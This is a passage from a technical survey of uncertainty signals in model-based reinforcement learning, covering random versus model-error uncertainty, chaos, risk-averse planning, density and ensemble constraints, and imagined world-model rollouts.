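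Compliance with the symmetry is weaker evidence, because wrong predictions can also satisfy it. In the corridor, the models predict that a forward push moves the robot from 10 to 11 meters and that a backward push returns it to 10. These predictions satisfy the symmetry, but the wall makes the first movement impossible. The symmetry also has to hold in the real environment. *An Investigation of Time Reversal Symmetry in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) added time-reversed copies of transitions to an agent's training data. In some irreversible environments, the copies hindered learning because they showed physically impossible movements.

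To detect the wall in advance, the robot needs information beyond its recorded positions and pushes, such as a floor plan or a distance sensor reading. The designer can then forbid any plan that crosses the wall, whatever the models predict.

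## Frequently visited states that are hard to predict

Even with thousands of recordings of a state, a model may be unable to predict what happens next. The outcome may be random, the dynamics may be chaotic (tiny errors grow quickly even though nothing is random), or the dynamics may be too complex for the type of model the designer chose. Density is high in all three cases, so a familiarity signal gives no warning. Models also usually disagree little at a single step. The noise σ that each ensemble member predicts is large when the outcome is random or the dynamics are too complex for the model, but small when the dynamics are chaotic.

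### A fork with two outcomes

Suppose a cart rolls down a track to a fork and ends up 1 meter to the left or right, each half the time. The agent can't observe anything that predicts the side or do anything to change it. With 10,000 recorded runs, a model can estimate the probability of each side to within about half a percentage point. Well-trained ensemble members therefore all correctly predict close to 50/50, even though the outcome of the next run remains unpredictable.

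Ensemble members that output a mean and a standard deviation also agree. If the cart ends up 1 meter to the left or right of center, their means differ by only about 0.01 meters, although each member predicts a lot of noise, with a standard deviation of about 1 meter. But a bell curve centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1 meter gives a 38% probability to positions within half a meter of the center, where the cart never ends up.

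Huang (2026), in *MDN-VJEPA*, tested what this does to a planner. A simulated robot had to get past an obstacle, and after each action it randomly took one of two routes. Huang's world model predicts a mixture of several bell curves, each with its own probability, so it can represent both routes. When the planner used only the mixture's average path, the robot collided in 55.6% of trials, because an average path can look safe even when one of the two routes hits the obstacle. When the planner used the whole mixture from the same trained model, collisions fell to 0.25%. With a model that predicts a single bell curve, the robot almost never collided, but its paths were about 25% longer because the broad curve made the planner take a wide detour.

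A designer can mistake this kind of randomness for disagreement. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) draws several possible futures from one stochastic model, treats them as an ensemble and uses their variance as a disagreement signal. At the fork, that variance would be 1 square meter even if the model were perfect. The method is meant for exploration when the agent sees only part of its surroundings, where an outcome that seems random may depend on something the agent can find out, such as what is behind a door. At the fork, no further observation would help the agent predict the outcome.

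The variance predicted by a mixture model can be misread in a similar way. Huang splits it into the average variance within the possible futures and the variance between their means. The formula has the same form as the total ensemble variance described earlier, but here the means are alternative outcomes within one model, not predictions from several models. At the fork, the variance between the means is 1 square meter even though the model has plenty of data. Huang warns against reading the two parts as aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and notes that estimating uncertainty about the model itself would require an ensemble or a similar method.

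### The noisy television

Researchers who study exploration have long known a version of this problem, which *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces to work by Schmidhuber in 1991. A "curious" agent gets a bonus wherever its predictions are wrong, because errors often mean there is something left to learn. But if it finds a television showing random static, its predictions stay wrong however long it watches, so it keeps collecting the bonus.

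In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) define the bonus as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. Even for a perfect model, the average bonus equals the entropy of the outcome, a measure of its randomness. The bonus would be log 2, or about 0.69, on every visit to the fork, but zero in a corridor with fully predictable movement once the agent had learned it.

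They also tested the problem in a simulated maze, because it had not appeared in their experiments on video games. The maze had nine rooms, with a reward only in the room farthest from the start. Without a curiosity bonus, the agent never found the reward. With the bonus, it typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although after long training some agents still learned to reach the reward consistently.

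One remedy is to reward the agent for improvements in its predictions rather than for errors, but this takes a lot of computation. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) changes the prediction task instead. A network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The correct answer depends only on the current observation, so it does not matter whether the next one is random. The designer can also make the second network flexible enough to match the first. The remaining error comes mainly from having seen few similar observations. In a test with handwritten digits, the error on new images of a digit fell as the number of training images of that digit rose.

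The error therefore signals how familiar a state is, even though it comes from a prediction task. It is also related to model disagreement, since Burda and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, it estimates the variance of an ensemble with randomized priors whose task is to predict zero everywhere. Under either interpretation, the error does not measure how hard the dynamics are to predict.

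*Simulus* (2025) uses a world model with four output networks that each predict the next observation, and its agent explores where their predictions disagree most. Once all four have learned how the static varies, they should agree, and the agent should stop seeking out the television.

The same mistake can make a cautious planner avoid the television rather than seek it out. If the planner subtracts predicted noise from the reward, each step near the television lowers its score, so it may take a longer route even though the screen is harmless.

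### Chaos

The logistic map is a standard example of chaos. It turns a number x between 0 and 1 into

4x(1 − x)

and repeats this at every step. If x = sin²θ, the next value is sin²(2θ), so every step doubles the angle θ and any error in it. Over 20 steps, an error grows by a factor of about a million. The table compares two starting values that differ by one millionth.

| Step | First path | Second path | Difference |
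|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.91 |

A million recorded steps would put more than 6,000 examples in every hundredth of the range, so density is high everywhere. Suppose each ensemble member's prediction of the next value is off by about one millionth. Given the same state, the members disagree by about one millionth, and the noise they predict is similarly small. These signals are correct, because each step is accurate. Adding them up along a rollout doesn't reveal the problem either, since twenty disagreements of one millionth total 0.00002, while the forecast can be off by almost 1.

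The designer can expose the problem by comparing whole rollouts, in which each ensemble member continues from its own predictions, and measuring how far apart the members' states are at each step. The rollouts separate much like the two paths in the table. If the plan can tolerate an error of 0.01, they remain useful for about 13 steps. Making every model a thousand times more accurate would add only ten more steps.

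This test needs a full rollout from every member, and it can still miss errors in the starting state. If a sensor is off by one millionth and the models are nearly perfect, they will all predict the same wrong path. The designer should therefore also vary the starting state within the sensor's margin of error.

An agent can also be too cautious if it measures disagreement by comparing the members' predicted states. The logistic map's individual values are unpredictable after 30 steps, but over a long run they nearly always average about 0.5. If the reward depends only on that average, the members' predicted returns will agree and be accurate even though their predicted states differ completely.

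In an environment with real randomness, rollouts diverge by chance as well as through model error. The usual procedure picks a random ensemble member at each step, then a random outcome from that member's prediction. This treats differences between members as randomness in the environment, so the imagined states spread out too much. In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) present Infoprop, a method that estimates the environment's noise and keeps it, but tries to remove the extra spread caused by the members' differences.

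Infoprop also calculates how uncertain the real next state remains once the model has produced its sample. For a single number, the remaining variance is

A · E / (A + E)

where A is the variance of the predicted noise and E is the variance of the members' means. In the earlier driving example, this gives about 0.007 square meters behind the taxi and 0.23 behind the snowplow. Unlike the total ensemble variance, this measure ranks the snowplow higher, because it is near zero whenever the members agree, however noisy the outcome. Infoprop converts the remaining uncertainty into a loss of information. It ends the rollout when the loss at one step, or the total so far, is too large.

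Frauenknecht and colleagues report substantially longer rollouts and better data in tests on simulated robots, where the agents can still collect new experience. Their method assumes that the average of the models has negligible bias, which rules out mistakes that the models share. It also adds up losses from single steps, so it would probably miss the problem with the logistic map, where the loss at each step is tiny.

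### A model that is too simple

Suppose two switches control a sliding door, which moves 1 meter to the right if the switches are in different positions and 1 meter to the left if they are in the same position. The recordings contain each of the four combinations 2,500 times. The designer chose a model that can only add up a separate effect for each switch. But each switch's effect depends on the position of the other, and averages to zero. The best model of this type therefore predicts a movement of 0 for every combination, with a σ of 1 meter.

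Every ensemble member arrives at practically the same wrong average, because that average gives the lowest error on the recordings.

| | Recorded examples | One-step disagreement | Predicted noise | Could a better model predict the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 10,000 | about 0.01 m | 1 m | No |
| Logistic map | Over 6,000 in each hundredth of the range | about 0.000001 | about 0.000001 | Yes, but only for a few more steps |
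| Door | 10,000 | about 0.02 m | 1 m | Yes, exactly |

All three signals are nearly the same for the fork and the door, so a designer cannot tell from predicted noise whether an outcome is random or the model is too simple.

*JUCAL* (2026) acknowledges that ensembles of overly simple models count this kind of error as aleatoric, but argues that the problem disappears if the models are flexible enough. That is true for the door, which a model with one extra term for the combination of the two switches would predict perfectly. However, *Position* (2025) shows that regularization can cause the same problem by keeping flexible models from using their flexibility. In an experiment with artificial data, it kept an ensemble of neural networks from learning the true function in one region. The data there had almost no noise, yet the ensemble predicted too much noise and its members disagreed little.

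Researchers also differ on what to call this error. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) describes three views, only one of which counts a wrong type of model as part of epistemic uncertainty. The paper says most practitioners ignore the issue. *DEUP* (2021) warns that a learner relying only on the variance of its predictions can be "confidently wrong".

Because the recordings cover these states well, the designer can look for the cause by comparing recordings with the same input. At the door, recordings with the same switch positions always have the same outcome, while outcomes at the fork vary even when the input is the same. The designer can also train a larger model. If its error on held-out recordings is much lower, the smaller model was too simple. If the error does not fall, the outcome may be random, or the recordings may lack something that determines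 it. For example, if the camera could not see the second switch, outcomes at the door would also vary for the same input, and only a better sensor would help.

### Whether caution should cover randomness

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, argue that an agent should avoid bad outcomes whether they come from chance or from an inaccurate model. For each imagined step, their method, 1R2R, draws ten possible next states from an ensemble of five models. These states vary both because the models disagree and because each model predicts a range of outcomes. 1R2R estimates the future reward from each state and picks one at random to continue the rollout, with worse states made more likely. It has no separate uncertainty penalty. The policy trains on an even mix of these pessimistic rollouts and recorded data.

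One version uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 0.5, the next state always comes from the worst five of the ten. Rigter and colleagues derive the effect for a simple case in which all the distributions are bell curves and the value of the next state changes by K points per unit. The risk-adjusted value is then

V − c · |K| · √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

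Here V is the value of the average next state, σ_A is the predicted noise, σ_E is the spread of the models' means, and c depends on α and is about 0.8 when α = 0.5. If K is 1 point per meter, the penalty is about 1.6 points for following the taxi and 1.4 for following the snowplow, so the agent is slightly more cautious behind the taxi. Unlike a penalty on σ alone, this penalty includes the factor K, which is zero for static on a television because the static does not affect future reward. The agent therefore gives up no reward to avoid it.

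In one test, the agent had to exchange 100 units of one currency for another before a deadline while the rate changed at random. The table shows the average return over all runs and over the worst 10% of runs.

| Version | Worst 10% of runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 |
| Without the shift toward worse outcomes | 31.4 | 99.7 |
| With one model instead of an ensemble | 61.3 | 80.1 |

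Risk aversion doubled the return in the worst runs but lowered the average by about a fifth. The version with a single model did almost as well, so most of the benefit on this task came from avoiding randomness rather than disagreement between models. CODAC, an earlier risk-averse method without a dynamics model, did slightly better in the worst runs, with a return of 67.6.

Other tasks did not show the same trade-off. In a simulation of HIV treatment with drugs whose effect varied at random, 1R2R scored 53.9 in the worst runs and 73.5 on average. RAMBO, a pessimistic method that maximizes average return, scored almost the same, with 52.5 and 73.3. On simulated robots pushed by random forces, the results depended on the recordings. On a one-legged hopper under strong forces, using everything recorded while a policy was being trained, 1R2R scored 51.4 in the worst runs, compared with 30.5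 without the shift. On a two-legged walker under strong forces, using a mixture of recordings from partly trained and expert policies, it scored only 10.8, while conservative Q-learning scored 55.5 without treating risk specially.

The shift also helped on some robots with no randomness, where the only uncertainty comes from model error. Without it, training became unstable on several datasets. 1R2R can therefore serve as a caution signal for an inaccurate model, but it also makes the agent somewhat averse to chance. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish model error from chance, and suggest measures that would let a designer set the aversion to each separately. Each of their models also predicts a single bell curve, which represents a fork badly.

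The opposing view is that a risk-neutral agent, which cares only about its average return, should not give up any of that return to avoid randomness. As Zidan and colleagues note, a policy that maximizes expected return in a stochastic model already averages over random outcomes. Suppose one side of the fork is worth 90 points and the other 110, while a different route is always worth 95. The fork is worth 100 on average, but a noise penalty of 10 points, which more recordings would not lower, would make the agent choose the other route. Over 100 trips it would lose about 500 points, far more than the 100 points by which the fork's total typically varies by chance.

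A planner that maximizes average reward still takes accidents into account if the reward includes a penalty for crashing, because even a small chance of a crash lowers the expected return. In Huang's navigation test, the planner that minimized average cost collided in 0.25% of trials. A planner that used CVaR on the same predictions lowered this to 0.16%, with paths of nearly the same length. Most of the safety came from considering both possible routes, and extra risk aversion added little. But that test used an accurate model and a cost function that included collisions.

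A designer may still have good reasons to avoid randomness. For example, a patient who receives a treatment once and is harmed by it doesn't benefit from its good average result across many patients. In such cases, risk aversion is part of the goal and should apply to randomness in the reward, not to every unpredictable detail of the state.

The case for ignoring predicted noise also assumes that the noise is real. At the door, a risk-neutral planner without a noise penalty would assign equal chances to moving left and right for every switch combination. If moving right earned 100 points and moving left lost 120, it would expect to lose 10 points and leave the switches alone, although the right combination would earn 100 every time. If moving left lost only 80, it would expect to gain 10 points from any combination and might choose one that loses 80 every time. A noise penalty could prevent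 that loss, but it would not help the planner find the combination that works.

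## What happens when a planner optimizes against each signal

A caution signal can be accurate on randomly chosen plans and still fail on the plan that the planner picks. Suppose a planner compares 10,000 plans, and the model greatly overrates 100 of them. If the signal catches each overrated plan with a probability of 99%, it misses one of the 10,000 on average, which a test on random plans would rarely reveal. But the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted reward among those that pass, and an overrated plan that passes is likely to be that plan. If the misses are independent, at least one of the 100 gets through in about 63% of decisions. If the planner compares 100,000 plans, 1,000 of them overrated, at least one gets through in almost every decision.

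A planner can defeat a familiarity signal by taking common actions that lead to a state where no action is common. It can defeat a disagreement signal by finding a point where the models agree by accident. This is especially a risk when the planner follows the signal's gradient.

### Common actions that lead to rare places

Suppose a delivery robot's recordings include a junction with two exits. Turning right leads down a ramp to a loading dock, where the operators usually stopped recording. Turning left leads to a hall that the robot can circle indefinitely. Right turns make up 20% of the recorded transitions and left turns 10%. A planner that requires a density of at least 0.05 for the next action accepts both exits, even though every action at the dock falls below that threshold. Checking two steps ahead does not reveal the problem, because driving down the ramp is also common in the recordings.

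Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, score an action by the lowest density the agent will have to accept from now on if it chooses its later actions well:

G(s₀,a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of [max over t ≥ 0 of −log p(s_t,a_t)]

The maximum finds the least familiar step on a path, and the minimum finds the path on which that step is as familiar as possible. The name comes from control theory, where a Lyapunov function gives each state a number that a suitable controller can always keep from rising. G has the same property because every state-action pair can be followed by an action whose G is no higher. So if the first action has a G of at most −log c, the agent can keep the density at or above c forever. This guarantee requires an exact G and a deterministic environment.

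To compute G, the designer starts with −log p for every pair and repeatedly applies the backup rule

G(s,a) ← max{ −log p(s,a), min over a′ of G(s′,a′) }

where s′ is the next state. The rule resembles the usual update for Q-values, but it takes a maximum where that update adds up rewards. For the delivery robot, two rounds are enough.

| State and action | Density | G at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
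|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, turn right | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 6.91 |
| Ramp, drive down | 0.20 | 1.61 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Dock, any action | 0.001 | 6.91 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Junction, turn left | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Hall, keep circling | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Each round propagates the dock's low density back by one step. A density threshold of 0.05 corresponds to a G of 3.00, so the planner is now allowed only to turn left.

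A three-step density check would also have caught this problem, but Kang and colleagues prove that no fixed horizon is always long enough. In their example, an agent on a line gains a point for each step right and loses one for each step left. For a horizon of ten steps, every recorded move on the way to either end has a density of 1/22. The recorded agent always stood still at the left end, but at the right end it tried so many different actions that each one is rare. A planner that checks densities ten steps ahead goes to the right end, where it has no common action to take, even if it knows the dynamics and the densities perfectly. A threshold on state density would not help, because the right end is as common in the data as the left end.

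The guarantee covers density but not reward. A planner constrained by G goes left and stops there, losing ten points on the way, while the other route would have earned ten.

The constraint leaves the agent more or less freedom depending on how the data were collected. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional system that spirals outward without control. When the data came from random actions, the agent could remain at high density only in a very small region, but when they came from a stabilizing controller, most of the dense region remained usable.

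In practice the agent has to learn G from recordings. One neural network estimates G, and another learns to choose the action with the lowest estimate. The second network therefore favors actions whose G the first underestimates, just as a reward planner favors actions that its model overrates. To counter this, Kang and colleagues add a term adapted from conservative Q-learning, which raises the estimated G of actions outside the recordings. They also sometimes multiply the future G by a discount factor, which helps the theoretical analysis but weakens the guarantee. With a factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.05, the guaranteed density ten steps later is only about 0.0002, even if the networks make no errors.

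### Testing look-ahead

Kang and colleagues tested their method on three simulated tasks. A one-legged hopper had to reach a chosen position, and a lunar lander had to land on a chosen pad. In SimGlucose, which simulates a diabetes patient, a controller had to use insulin to keep blood glucose near 140. The recordings for these tasks contained about 8.5 million, 1.65 million and 1 million transitions, respectively. At each step the planner sampled 1,024 actions, or 8,000 for the lander, discarded those that failed a constraint, and chose the remaining action with the best predicted reward.

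Kang and colleagues compared four planners. One was constrained by G, one by a density from a normalizing flow, and one by the variance across an ensemble of five dynamics models, while the fourth had no constraint. In their charts, the planner with G performed best on all three tasks. The density and ensemble constraints also improved on the unconstrained planner, which rarely succeeded.

The outcome depended heavily on the threshold, which Kang and colleagues expressed as the percentage of recorded transitions that score below it. At 0, the hopper fell over, because the constraint did little to stop the planner from exploiting the model. At 50, it hopped to its goal, and at 100, it stood still. The recordings include stopping, so the hopper can satisfy the constraint without doing the task by standing still in familiar states indefinitely. The comparison used whichever threshold worked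 best for each method, and a designer with only recordings could not choose one that way.

The test does not show that density is a better signal than disagreement, because the planner looked only one step ahead in every task and G was the only constraint with information about later steps. A fair comparison would give both signals the same look-ahead, which is possible because the backup rule works with any score. If a designer replaces −log p with ensemble variance, the rule gives the lowest disagreement the agent will have to accept later. Latent safety filters look ahead on ensemble uncertainty in a similar way. MOReL also looks ahead in effect, because a policy trained on long rollouts learns to avoid states that lead to HALT.

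Hand labeling also favored G. For the hopper and the lander, the researchers labeled recorded failures as having very low density before training G. They also used the failure rate to measure how often the agent left the data. G was therefore trained with information about failures that the ordinary density model apparently lacked. G also performed best on SimGlucose, which had no such labels, so the labels do not explain its whole advantage.

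### A distance that a planner can follow

A gradient-based planner calculates how a small change in each action would affect the predicted total, then adjusts all the actions at once. This is efficient when a plan contains thousands of numbers, but the signal's slope must be accurate as well as its value. Suh and colleagues point out that a signal with a small error in its value can have a large error in its slope. For example, if a learned signal is off by 0.01·cos(1000x), its value is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope can be wrong by as much as 10.

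The ordinary distance to the nearest recording has another problem, because its slope changes abruptly wherever a different recording becomes the nearest. Suh and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version. Apart from a constant, its square is

D(x) = −σ² · log Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / (2σ²))

where x is the state and action, and σ sets the amount of smoothing. As σ approaches 0, D approaches half the squared distance to the nearest recording. With a larger σ, more recordings influence the result.

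Too much smoothing can lead the planner away from the data. In the earlier example, drivers steered by −0.5 or +0.5 to pass a post on either side. If the planner starts at 0.1 and reduces D with σ = 0.1, it ends at almost exactly +0.5. With σ = 1, it ends at 0 and hits the post, because the only minimum of D lies halfway between the two recorded actions. Suh and colleagues therefore reduce σ in stages during the search. They prove that, as σ shrinks to zero, gradient descent on D ends at a recorded example from almost any starting point.

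Smoothed distance can also be written in terms of a density. Let p_σ be the density of the recordings after adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each one. This is a kernel density estimate with bell curves of width σ, so −σ² log p_σ(x) equals D(x) plus a constant. Reducing the smoothed distance and raising the log density therefore move a plan in the same direction. A network can learn that direction with the denoising method described earlier, so the planner doesn't have to compare each query with every recording. The learned direction is reliable only where noisy examples fell during training, and a very small σ leaves most of the space uncovered.

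### Bounding the model's error by distance

The error bound by Suh and colleagues, mentioned earlier, uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the model's error can change per unit of distance. Their proof gives

error(x) ≤ error(x_c) + L · √(2D(x) + 2σ² log N)

where x_c is the nearest recorded example and N is the number of recordings. When σ is close to 0, the square root is just the distance to x_c. If the error there is 0.02 meters, L is 0.5 and the distance is 0.2, the error at x is at most 0.12 meters.

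Smoothing makes the bound looser. With a million recordings and σ = 0.1, the square root can reach 0.53 even at a recorded example.

Suh and colleagues regard this bound as an advantage over ensembles, whose variance is not related to the error as simply. But a designer rarely knows L. Suh and colleagues suggest estimating it from how fast the error changes between pairs of recordings, which works only if the error changes no faster elsewhere. In the corridor with the unseen wall, the model's error is zero at every recording, so the estimated L is also zero, and the bound wrongly implies that the model's prediction at the wall is perfect.

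### Accidental agreement

Ensemble variance can have minima where there are no data. Suppose two models predict 3 and 5 at an unrecorded input, and 6 and 4 at another one nearby. The first model's prediction goes from below the second's to above it, so if both change continuously, they must be equal somewhere in between. The variance there is zero whatever the true outcome is, and a planner that moves toward lower variance can stop at that point.

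The models disagree almost everywhere in this region, unlike at the wall, where they shared a mistake because they had all learned the same rule. A test on random inputs would therefore make the signal look reliable. Exact agreement becomes less likely with more models or more numbers to predict, but the variance can still have local minima where gradient descent gets stuck.

Suh and colleagues compared the signals on a cart-pole, a cart that has to swing a pole upright by moving back and forth. They planned over 60 steps, using a dynamics model trained on a million transitions from a limited region. Without a penalty, the plan left that region and failed in the true system. Their method, score-guided planning, succeeded. It adds βσ² log p_σ to the reward at each step, where β sets the weight of the penalty.

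Suh and colleagues also used the variance of six dynamics models as the penalty and optimized it with both gradient search and the cross-entropy method, which samples action sequences, keeps the best few and samples again around them. The cross-entropy method converged much more slowly but ended with a better result. This surprised them, and they suspect that the gradient search got stuck in local minima that random sampling can escape. If so, an ensemble that works well with one planner may fail with another.

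A second experiment shows that sampling also has limits. The task was to move a dot to a goal, but each action was a 32-by-32-pixel image, so a 15-step plan contained 15,360 numbers. The table shows each plan's cost (lower is better) in the model and in the true environment.

| Penalty and search method | Planned cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| None, gradient search | 0.8 | 1,862 |
| Density, gradient search | 88 | 125 |
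| Ensemble variance, gradient search | 4,032 | 1,380 |
| Ensemble variance, cross-entropy method | 2,245 | 2,902 |

The unpenalized planner found a plan with a near-zero predicted cost but a very high actual cost, a clear case of model exploitation. The two ensemble planners failed differently, because their searches did not find plans that looked good even in the model. This time the sampling planner had a higher actual cost than the gradient planner, probably because random samples cover so little of a 15,360-dimensional space. Limited memory also restricted it to five models, compared with ten for the gradient planner.

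Suh and colleagues also tested a situation much like the unseen wall. A simulated robot could move freely except in a pit, where it got stuck. The data included no recordings from the pit. The planner with the ensemble penalty chose a path through the pit because the models confidently predicted free motion there, and the robot got stuck. Score-guided planning took the robot around the pit, but only with suitable values of β and σ. With a small β the robot entered the pit, and with a large one it made no progress toward the goal. If σ was too large, the learned gradient pointed toward the average of the data, which was in the pit.

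### From benchmarks to a real robot

On D4RL, score-guided planning scored higher than MOPO on seven of nine datasets, averaging 52.9 to MOPO's 31.2. Conservative Q-learning averaged 59.3. Suh and colleagues present the result against MOPO as a win over ensembles, but MOPO does not penalize disagreement, and it trains a policy, while their method plans at every step. MOReL does penalize disagreement. Its published hopper scores are much higher on two of the three datasets both methods used and about equal on the third, but MOReL added a velocity measurement, so this comparison is uncertain too.

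In the hardware test, a robot pushed a box to a goal. The dynamics model tracked markers on the box and learned from 100 demonstrations, which contained only 750 transitions. The table shows the average final cost over five trials.

| Goal | Score-guided planning | No penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 8.9 | 51.2 |
| Center | 7.7 | 35.9 |
| Right | 9.1 | 61.4 |

These differences are large, and they show that a density penalty can work with very little data. But the hardware test had no ensemble penalty for comparison, so it does not show which signal is better. Score-guided planning was also slow, taking one to two seconds per round.

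### Gradient-based planning in world models

The same problem appears in world models trained on images. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) studies a world model that predicts the features an image network extracts from each frame. Its training data are fixed recordings, many of them expert demonstrations. The planner starts with random actions and adjusts them to bring the predicted final state closer to the goal. This objective does not keep the actions similar to the recorded ones, so the search can reach states that are rare or absent in the training data, and the model's errors accumulate from one predicted step to the next.

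Gradients make this worse because they let a planner combine many tiny changes. Suppose a prediction depends on 1,000 numbers and changes by 1 for each unit of change in any of them. Changing every number by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the prediction by about 0.3. If a planner uses the gradient to choose each direction, changes of the same size move the prediction by 10. A designer who tests the model with random noise would therefore greatly underestimate how far a planner can move its predictions.

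Parthasarathy and colleagues try two remedies. Online World Modeling runs the planner's actions in a simulator, adds the true results to the training data and continues training the model. Adversarial World Modeling needs no simulator. For each recorded transition, it looks for small changes to the state and action that increase the model's prediction error the most, then trains the model to predict the recorded next state despite those changes:

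minimize over θ: average of [max over small δ_z, δ_a of ‖f_θ(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²]

Here f_θ is the world model with weights θ, z and z′ are the latent states before and after the action a, and δ_z and δ_a are the changes to z and a. The target is only approximately right, because a slightly different action would lead to a slightly different next state. Large changes to the visual features reduced performance considerably.

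The table shows success rates over 50 trials per task. The last column uses the cross-entropy method with the original model.

| Task | Original model, gradients | Online, gradients | Adversarial, gradients | Original model, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Move a ball through a maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Pass through a door | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
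| Reach with a two-joint arm | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

Adversarial training also helped with arranging a rope, raising the score on a 100-point similarity scale from 17.7 to 39.5, the same as with sampling. In a test with a pile of small particles, the score rose from 74.1 to 78.7, slightly below sampling's 80.3. On the block-pushing task, gradient-based planning took less than a tenth as long as sampling.

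The online method adds data from where the planner goes, but this helped only in the maze. If a lack of such data were the main problem, it should have helped on every task. The first version of the paper said that both methods could reverse the gap in model error between training and planning. The revised version concludes that the online method does not reduce the gap between the model and the simulator, and that missing data are not necessarily the cause of that gap. It emphasizes the shape of the objective, meaning how the predicted distance to the goal changes with the actions. Adversarial training removed many local minima from this objective, while the online method hardly changed its smoothness.

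That conclusion rests on three tasks and a single pass of additional training, so more planner-generated data might still help. Adversarial training also changes two things at once, exposing the model to altered states and actions and smoothing the objective. Still, the results suggest that familiarity alone is not enough, since the online method made the planner's states more common in the training data, but the planner succeeded no more often on two of the three tasks.

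*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) also identifies sensitive gradients and local minima as the main obstacles, but changes the planner instead of the model. Its planner treats the states along a plan as variables, optimizes them in parallel, and adds randomness to the search. It blocks gradients through the model's state inputs but keeps gradients through the actions, which behave better in models that work from images.

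## Imagined rollouts that drift back to familiar states

A world model starts a rollout from a real observation, but it bases every later prediction on states it has imagined. A familiarity or disagreement signal computed along the rollout therefore scores imagined states too. If the rollout drifts from an unfamiliar state toward common ones, both signals become reassuring, even though the real robot may still be in the unfamiliar state.

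### Predicting without observations

The recurrent state-space model (RSSM) is a common type of world model, best known from a series of agents called Dreamer. Its latent state has two parts. One is a memory, h, which a recurrent network updates at every step from the previous latent state and action. The other, z, describes the current situation, and the model can obtain it in two ways:

with an observation: z ~ q(z | h, o)

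without an observation: z ~ p(z | h)

Here o is the new camera image, and q and p are learned probability distributions. Training makes the latent state detailed enough to reconstruct the image. It also pulls p toward q, so the model learns to predict the latent state it would have encoded if it had the image.

While the robot acts, each new image corrects the latent state. During planning there are no new images, so the model draws the latent state z from p, feeds it back in and repeats. Latent density, distance to recorded latent states and disagreement among latent predictors all take these imagined states as input. None of them measures how far an imagined state is from the one the robot would really reach.

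In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) measured how much information an RSSM can lose this way in a driving simulator. They trained a small network, called a probe, to detect an obstacle from the latent state. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random state with an obstacle above a random state without one, so 0.5 is chance. The probe scored 0.85 on states that included the current image, 0.79 after one imagined step and 0.71 after 15. Disagreement among five latent predictors scored 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15, so it did not indicate that the obstacle was fading from the rollout. Without obstacle coordinates from the simulator, the car avoided none of nine obstacles.

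These results come from one trained model. The probe learned only from states with images, so it may work less well on imagined states for that reason alone. The planner rewarded disagreement to encourage exploration, so it would not have been cautious even if the signal had worked.

### A recovery that happens only in the model

Suppose one latent number describes a running robot. Values near 0 mean normal running, and 8 means the robot is lying on its back. Nearly all the recordings show running, and their values follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The fallen robot stays down, so the true value remains 8. But three ensemble members have learned to multiply the value at each step by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 respectively. The rollout uses the average of their predictions.

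| Step | True value | Imagined value | Error | Range of the members' next predictions | Density, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1.6 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0.2 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 0.88 |

By step 4, disagreement has dropped to a sixteenth of its earlier value and the density is close to its maximum, but the error is the largest it has been. If the robot earns reward for running, the model also predicts reward that a fallen robot will not get.

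Comparing whole rollouts exposes chaos but does not help much here. If each member continued from its own predictions, their values after five steps would be 0.08, 0.25 and 0.62. These values would differ by at most 0.54, but each would be wrong by more than 7.

### The "Biased Dreams" experiments

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a similar pattern in two versions of the RSSM, one with continuous latent variables and one with discrete ones. Their four simulated tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. They trained each version five times per task, for a million environment steps each time. They also trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state.

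For each trained model, the researchers picked the ten states with the lowest ensemble disagreement as familiar starting points and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones. They ran ten 50-step rollouts from each, with the trained policy choosing actions from the imagined states. An extra decoder translated the latent states into body positions. The researchers then executed the same actions in the simulator and measured the average distance between predicted and true positions.

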